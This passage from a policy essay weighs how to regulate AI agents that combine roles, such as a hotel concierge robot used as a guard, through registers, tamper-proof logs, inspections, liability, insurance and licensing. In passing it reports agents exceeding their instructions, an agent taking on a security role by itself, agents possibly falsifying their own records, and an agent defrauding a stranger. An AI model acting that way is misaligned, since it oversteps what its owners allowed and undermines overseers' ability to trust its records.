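Registration makes the owner easy to find but doesn't automatically make the owner liable. Hadfield and Koh point out that few legal systems hold people responsible for acts they could neither foresee nor control. Blycha and colleagues argue against this kind of defence that the law requires only the general kind of harm to be foreseeable, not its exact course, and that published cases of agents exceeding their instructions have made such harm foreseeable. Their argument seems strong against an owner who gave a robot control of the exits, but weaker against one whose luggage robot malfunctioned in a way nobody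 had seen before.

A register could also record past violations. Hadfield and Koh ask whether one accidental breach should put an agent on a permanent blacklist, and warn that agents might be able to erase or falsify their records. The record should probably be tied to both the owner and the model, because an owner could escape a record tied only to the robot by replacing it, and a careless owner could escape one tied only to the model by switching to another.

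Buyers can set purchasing conditions before any law passes. A hotel chain could refuse to buy robots whose owners can add guarding functions without the maker's approval, and a city could attach the same condition to its grants. The buyer's own staff would check compliance, at no cost to a regulator. This works for large buyers with a reputation to protect. It does little to stop an owner who wants the extra function, because that owner would be checking their own compliance.

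### Inspection, logs and incident reports

The robot's log should be stored where neither the robot nor the owner can alter it. It should record each reserved act, who authorised it, and which version of the agent performed it. It doesn't need to include every conversation with guests, and keeping those would create a new privacy problem.

Inspectors could check logs and also make unannounced visits, posing as guests to see whether the concierge lets them leave. Suppose a country has 10,000 hotels with robots, and 20 inspectors each make five visits a week for 45 weeks a year. They would make 4,500 visits a year, so the average hotel would get one about every two years. At £300 a visit, this would cost £1.35 million a year. A visit might easily miss a function that the owner switches on only at night, but comparing the log with the register would cover every night between visits, provided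 the log is complete.

Incident reports would also help the regulator enforce the rule. The hotel would report any emergency action by an agent and every use of force or confinement, even if nobody was hurt. The regulator could compare these reports with police calls and hospital records to find hotels that failed to report incidents. Each report should identify the robot, model version and human supervisor involved. England's health service lacked this kind of detail for its physician associates.

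Splitting the roles between companies makes inspection harder. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems that one organisation governs alone, systems in which several organisations follow shared rules, and open environments with no central authority. A hotel that owns both robots can inspect both, but if it hires a guard robot from a security firm, it can no longer set that robot's permissions or read its full log. The hotel and the firm would need to agree in advance on who keeps the records, who can stop the guard, and who reports an injury. A rule that forces hotels to separate the roles should include these duties, or it could replace one accountable owner with two companies that blame each other.

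### Insurance and penalties

Insurers could inspect a robot before covering it and charge more if it can use force. This would give owners a financial reason not to use a concierge robot as a guard. But insurers need past claims to set a sensible price, and no one has a long record of claims against robot guards. Blycha and colleagues warn that many deployers would not use agents at all if the law made them liable without fault and they had no practical way to manage and insure the risk. The case for leaving the choice to deployers includes the question of whether paying damages could replace a rule altogether.

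The expected penalty has to exceed what the owner gains by breaking the rule. Suppose using the concierge as a night guard saves £40,000 a year in wages. If the owner has a 10% chance of being caught each year, the fine must exceed £400,000 to make the breach unprofitable on average. If better logs raise that chance to 50%, a fine of just over £80,000 is enough. A small hotel could not pay £400,000, so spending money on detection would probably deter it more than setting a fine that high.

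The law could also suspend the hotel's permission to use agents, or penalise a supplier that knowingly helps owners evade the rule, much as the UK penalises suppliers of unlicensed guards. *Intelligent AI Delegation* calls for continuous checks and automatic withdrawal of permissions. Automatic shutdown of a robot needs an exception, because cutting the power while it carries someone down a staircase could injure them. It would be safer to withdraw the robot's permission to perform the reserved acts but leave it able to finish a rescue, open doors and call for help.

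State bodies may escape most of these penalties. A role-segregation law could easily exempt the police, as New York State's bill on armed robots would. Even without an exemption, a police department would pay any fine with taxpayers' money. A legislature could instead withhold money for robots until the department publishes each robot's permitted roles, and require a public vote before the department adds another role. Courts could also refuse to admit evidence that a robot gathered outside its permitted roles, which would penalise the department without making taxpayers pay.

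## What is the case for leaving the choice to deployers?

Deployers know their own premises better than a regulator does, and if they must pay for the harm their agents cause, they have a reason to choose roles with care. This argument is strong for minor harms but weak for the use of force, because some deployers couldn't pay the damages for a death, and many people a robot wrongly stopped would never sue. The other arguments, about competence, cost, regulatory capture and the meaning of roles, count against a broad or badly drafted ban on combining roles, but none is a good reason to reject a narrow one, such as a rule that no agent may investigate its own work.

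| Argument | Effect on a ban on combining roles | Effect on a credential rule |
|---|---|---|
| Liability makes deployers careful | Defeats it for minor harms, but not for force | The same |
| A general model may be the better one | Defeats only a ban that counts every copy of a model as one agent | None, if any model may take the test |
| Small sites can't afford two systems | Defeats a ban with no allowance for small sites | Moderate, because testing is expensive |
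| Incumbents will capture the rule | Weak, if each banned pair has a stated conflict | Strong, because someone controls the approvals |
| Roles mean nothing for software | Defeats a ban written in job titles | Defeats credentials for whole professions, but not for specific tasks |

### Paying for the harm

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, set out the economic logic. A party spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident would do harm h, the best level of care for society is the one that minimises:

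x + p(x)h

A hotel that always had to pay for all the harm its AI agent caused would choose the right level of care out of self-interest. A regulator can't see how much harm each hotel might do, so it has to set one standard to suit the average. That standard makes a quiet guesthouse take more care than it needs to and lets a rowdy airport hotel take too little. A ban on combining roles is an especially blunt standard, because it treats both hotels alike however much they spend on safety.

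Liability also covers roles that no legislator has thought of. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that negligence law, which imposes a general duty to take reasonable care, suits general-purpose models because it is as flexible as they are. Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, also thinks existing law will cope better than critics expect, and notes that an AI treadmill doesn't pose the same risk as an AI demolition robot. A court can judge a concierge's new duty as soon as someone sues over it, whereas a list of forbidden role combinations would have to be amended to cover it. But Henderson favours specific legislation for AI activities that could be catastrophic.

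Deployers can't easily blame the software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), which Blycha and colleagues cite, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, AI agents are not legal persons anywhere, so the law attributes their acts to their owners. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that a deployer who can configure, constrain and stop an agent probably has legal control of it.

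*Acting with AI* (2026) considers an agent that makes a five-figure commitment when its user asked only for help arranging meetings or speaking engagements. Whoever failed to limit the agent's authority, including the deployer, may be liable. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, would hold users responsible in proportion to their ability to make an informed choice. By that standard, an owner who ignores the maker's warnings has little excuse.

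Liability works better for deliberate role stacking than for some other problems with agents. According to *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), the law can usually allocate responsibility if the user has firm control or the developer can foresee the harm, but agents can weaken that control and make harm harder to foresee. An owner who appoints a robot as a guard clearly controls that decision, but the owner's control is less clear when an agent takes on a security role by itself, as the shopkeeping agent Claudius tried to do.

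Kolt (2026) warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions very quickly. This is a serious worry about how a robot guard will behave. It matters less for the decision to use a robot as a guard, because a human owner makes that decision and can respond to the threat of a lawsuit.

### When damages are too small or never come

Shavell's model also shows when liability fails. Let q be the probability that a victim sues, and y the value of the hotel's assets. The hotel now minimises:

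x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Suppose a wrongful restraint could kill someone, and the death is valued as a £2 million harm. If the hotel has assets of £500,000 and families sue half the time, it has a financial reason to treat the death as a £250,000 harm. A safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of such a death by one percentage point is worth £20,000 a year to society but only £2,500 to the hotel, so the hotel won't buy it if it costs £10,000.

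In the model, liability alone is best only if victims always sue and the hotel can always pay in full. If the threat of damages is very weak, regulation alone does as well as using both. Between those extremes, using both is best. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the threat of damages makes many parties exceed it. This result favours a short list of restrictions backed by damages over either a long list or none, but it is theoretical and doesn't identify which restrictions to choose.

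The basic model assumes that each party knows its own risk. In an extension, the regulator knows some things that the parties don't, which fits robots well. A hotel owner knows the lobby, but a regulator with reports from 1,000 hotels would know more about how often a model mistakes guests for thieves. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) also lists administrative costs among the deciding factors, but these may favour liability, because courts act only when someone sues, while inspectors must also visit hotels that never hurt anyone.

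Shavell (2005) explains that parties that can't pay for the harm they might do also take up risky activities too often. One remedy is to require a minimum level of assets or insurance. Ramakrishnan warns that a company facing a ruinous claim may also gamble on even riskier activities because it has little left to lose. He is writing about AI developers and enormous harms, whereas an accident with a hotel robot will usually hurt one person at a time. A large hotel chain could pay for that harm, but a small guesthouse might not be able to.

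Many victims will have no practical way to sue. A guest whom a robot holds for ten minutes without good reason has been wronged, but a lawyer would probably cost more than the damages. Herbosch concedes that victims will struggle to prove negligence and causation because AI systems are complex and companies know far more about them than victims do.

Herbosch proposes borrowing the "loss of chance" rule from medical cases. If proper care would have given a victim a 30% chance of avoiding a £100,000 injury, the hotel would pay £30,000. Records would help too, and *Acting with AI* treats the full log of an agent's inputs, outputs and actions as the main evidence, but the deployer often holds that log. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier for victims to prove causation, but the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal.

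Immunities weaken liability further for public bodies. In the United States, qualified immunity often protects police officers from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. When a police robot does something new, there may be no earlier case that established the right. Leaving the choice to deployers is therefore riskiest when the deployer is the police, who are also among the most likely to use force.

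The prospect of paying damages may prevent a robot from killing someone, even though money cannot undo a death. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* supports strict liability for the most advanced AI, but acknowledges that ordinary damages fail to deter a company when the harm would bankrupt it. It suggests punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim. In the hotel example, a court could impose them after a minor injury that revealed a risk of death, while the owner could still pay.

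Liability can also discourage people from looking for problems. A hotel that measures how often its concierge grabs the wrong person creates evidence that can be used against it in court. Ramakrishnan, writing about frontier developers, suggests extra damages for those that fail to investigate, but doubts that this would be enough. In 2024 he argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, was the best way to regulate AI. He now calls liability alone inadequate and wants independent experts or officials to check developers' work before harm occurs.

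### Would insurers do the regulator's job?

Insurance could solve the problem of the hotel that can't pay. Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that insurance could also make AI safer, as the fire insurance that Benjamin Franklin promoted in Philadelphia rewarded safer building. Dattani and Kvist co-founded a company that insures AI, and Trout consults for it, so they would gain if others accepted the argument.

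Many insurers are now trying to avoid covering AI-related damage. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that US state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude such damage from corporate policies. Insurers often can't see which models a customer runs or what for, so they can't set a sensible price. Role stacking makes pricing harder, because an insurer may have priced coverage for a robot that carries bags without knowing that it now also guards the door.

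Specialist policies offer limits of up to $25–50 million, which should cover most injuries one hotel robot could cause. But as CSIS points out, many businesses can't do what they can't insure. If no insurer will cover a concierge that restrains people, deployers will face something close to a ban, without any public debate.

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) are sceptical of relying on insurance to make AI safer because of what happened with cyber insurance. Insurers had little data on attacks and relied on questionnaires that missed important details. They often set premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so better security did little to lower them. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for visible physical accidents, such as self-driving car crashes, which insurers may be able to predict once there are enough of them.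 Insurers may therefore learn to price injuries by robot guards, such as a broken arm in a hotel lobby, but they will probably never hear about most of the innocent people whom the robots follow or question.

### Would a rule put the worse system in charge?

Suppose the general-purpose concierge restrains one innocent person in 100,000 encounters, and a certified, purpose-built guard restrains two. If the rule makes the hotel use the certified guard, it doubles the number of innocent people restrained. Nobody has published such a comparison for guards, but there are several in medicine, and their results conflict.

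In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, a blinded study at several hospitals, clinicians ranked ChatGPT-5 Thinking, a general model, ahead of two specialised medical systems, OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, in 96.4% of their assessments. The study also cites a December 2025 comparison by Vishwanath and colleagues, in which ChatGPT answered 96.2% of medical knowledge questions correctly and OpenEvidence 89.6%. *HIVMedQA* (2025), a test of advice on treating HIV, found that extra training on medical material usually gave models no advantage over general ones. One possible reason is that narrow training makes a model less able to handle ambiguous cases. The exception was Google's MedGemma, which often came second.

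Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. In a blinded comparison, 149 doctors judged pairs of answers to 620 questions that other doctors had asked in practice. The table shows each system's win rate on accuracy minus its loss rate.

| System | Wins minus losses on accuracy |
|---|---|
| OpenEvidence (specialised) | +25 percentage points |
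| Claude Opus 4.8 (general) | −2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (general) | −2 |
| GPT-5.5 (general) | −21 |

The questions came from OpenEvidence's own platform, and the company emailed the surveys to the doctors, both of which could favour its product. The product also came first on questions from HealthBench, an independent set, but by a smaller margin (+14 points on accuracy). Its advantage was also smaller among doctors who had no OpenEvidence account.

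These studies compared different versions on different questions, so they don't establish that either kind of system is generally better. The software around a model also matters. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites tests in which clinical agents were modestly more accurate than their underlying models but took more than twice as long in some settings. A guard facing an attacker can't accept that delay, though a doctor may. It is therefore sensible to test the particular systems a hotel might buy and let general models compete.

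A certificate doesn't guarantee a good result. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) reports how few cleared devices have been tested for their effect on patients. A demanding test can also exclude an AI that is better than the human doing the job. *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* (Hunt, Dai and Abràmoff, 2025) cites studies in which eye doctors caught only 30–40% of cases, measured against the strictest standard. US regulators require an autonomous device to catch at least 80%, so those doctors would fail the test.

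The competence argument defeats a rule that only specialised models may guard, and a ban that treats every copy of a model as one agent, but not a ban that lets the hotel run the same model in two robots with separate memories. To oppose that last ban, a deployer would have to show that a robot guards better because it also carries bags. It might, since a concierge knows the guests, but that advantage would come from the robot's context rather than from the model being general.

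### The guesthouse with one robot

A second robot for guard duty would be a much larger expense per guest for a small guesthouse than for a big hotel. Suppose it costs £10,000 a year. A hotel that sells 50,000 guest nights a year would pay 20p for each, and a guesthouse that sells 2,000 would pay £5. Many guesthouses would probably go without a guard, which could leave their guests less safe.

Suppose 1,000 unguarded guesthouses suffer 20 serious assaults a year, and robots that both serve guests and use force would prevent ten of these but seriously injure four innocent people. A ban on combining the roles would then cause six more serious injuries a year than it prevented. If the robots would instead seriously injure 15 innocent people, the ban would prevent five more than it caused. Nobody seems to have measured either number for real guesthouses, so the access argument can't show that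 small sites would be safer without a ban. It does show that a regulator should count the assaults robots would prevent as well as the injuries they would cause.

The evidence on access is better in medicine, where it concerns the cost of approval. Hunt and colleagues report that a proper validation study for an autonomous diagnostic system often costs tens of millions of dollars. Partly because of cost, even the most widely used medical AI devices reach fewer than 1% of the patients who could benefit. The access argument therefore counts against a credential rule as well as a ban. But Hunt and colleagues suggest that state medical boards could license general models for specific tasks, with testing for each task. They don't propose leaving the choice to clinics.

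A guesthouse also has cheaper options than a second robot. Its concierge could watch for trouble and call a human guard who serves 20 guesthouses, though the guard might take ten minutes to arrive. A neighbour or an outside auditor could check the robot's work at little cost. A small site can therefore reasonably ask for an exception for some security work, but it has little reason to let a robot judge itself.

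An exception for small sites would conflict with the liability argument, because the deployers least able to afford a second robot are also least able to pay damages for a death. The exception could sensibly require proof of insurance, if an insurer will sell the policy.

### Who would write the list?

Established companies and professions can use safety rules to keep out competitors, as the Cicero Institute argues and as doctors once tried to do with midwives. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (Lovén, 2026) describes how AI could make this worse. If AI makes a task very cheap but the law still requires a licensed human to approve it, the price depends on how scarce licence holders are, and they can charge far more than the work costs. Lovén also warns that regulation can unintentionally favour large AI companies.

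In the hotel industry, guard firms might push for watching the lobby to count as security work. The maker of a purpose-built guard robot might ask for a test that suits its own machine. A robot maker might welcome a ban on combining roles, because each hotel would have to buy two robots.

Regulatory capture is a bigger danger for credentials than for bans, because whoever runs the test can delay a rival or raise the pass mark every year. A ban on combining roles needs no approvals, so lobbyists can influence only the list of barred pairs. Legislators could make that harder by requiring the law to state the conflict that justifies each entry, such as "the agent would investigate its own work", and by having entries expire after five years unless renewed.

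Regulatory capture is a reason to distrust the people who ask for a rule, but the rule may still be right. Deployers who oppose it also have an interest, since they save a guard's wages while guests and passers-by bear much of the risk.

### Do roles mean anything for software?

Human jobs group tasks together partly because people take years to train and can be in only one place at a time. Software has neither limit, and Hadfield and Koh note that agents may become good at applying what they learn in one field to another. On this view, "concierge" and "guard" are categories from human employment that agents don't need, and the law should regulate only acts, such as gripping a person, and permissions, such as control of a lock.

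Ramakrishnan, writing about liability, gives this view some support. A court might compare a diagnostic AI's error rate with that of doctors, but a general assistant that runs a whole house and burns it down has no obvious human equivalent. Boundaries between agents can also be arbitrary. Suppose a user reveals to one chatbot that they are suicidal, and a different chatbot from the same company later tells them where to find tall buildings. If the company were liable only when an individual chatbot had been negligent, it could reduce its liability by splitting the conversation between two models.Employing separate robots as a hotel's concierge and guard could have the same effect, unless the law holds the hotel responsible for the information both robots have.

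Lovén extends the argument to credentials. A licence certifies scarce human judgement, but AI now produces competent-looking judgement at almost no cost, so it is unclear what a doctor's licence certifies when a model has done most of the diagnosis. The argument is weak because judgement that looks competent may not be. Lovén himself argues that verified claims become scarcer as plausible ones become easier to produce. A hotel owner who can download ten robot guards that all seem competent needs a trustworthy test more than one who can hire from three known firms.

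Lovén therefore wants narrower credentials rather than none. They could certify a particular way of working with AI, or make the holder strictly liable for any AI output they sign. He compares this with aviation, where pilots need a type rating for particular aircraft as well as a general certificate. Hadfield and Koh also think a digital version of occupational licensing may be necessary in fields such as law, finance and critical infrastructure. For the concierge, the equivalent would be a credential for restraining adults in a hotel lobby using a stated version of the software, instead of a general security licence.

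The view that roles are meaningless also fits badly with relying on liability. An employer is normally liable for an employee's wrongs only if they fall within the scope of the job. In Ramakrishnan's example, a user sends an agent to buy party supplies, and it defrauds a stranger in an unrelated deal. Holding the user liable would be hard to justify under the usual rule. Anyone who wants courts to apply that rule to agents needs some account of what an agent's job is.

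Some conflicts also arise only when the same agent performs two particular acts, such as carrying a suitcase and then investigating its loss. Regulating each act separately would not cover these conflicts, but a list of forbidden pairs of acts would, without mentioning job titles.

Roles also matter to guests, who can't inspect a machine's permissions before they confide in it. Lovén argues that if an institution hands too much judgement to AI, the people it serves will stop accepting the institution's authority. Lovén proposes measuring this by how many people choose a human when offered one. A hotel could run that test by offering guests a human at the front desk before and after telling them that the AI concierge is allowed to restrain them.
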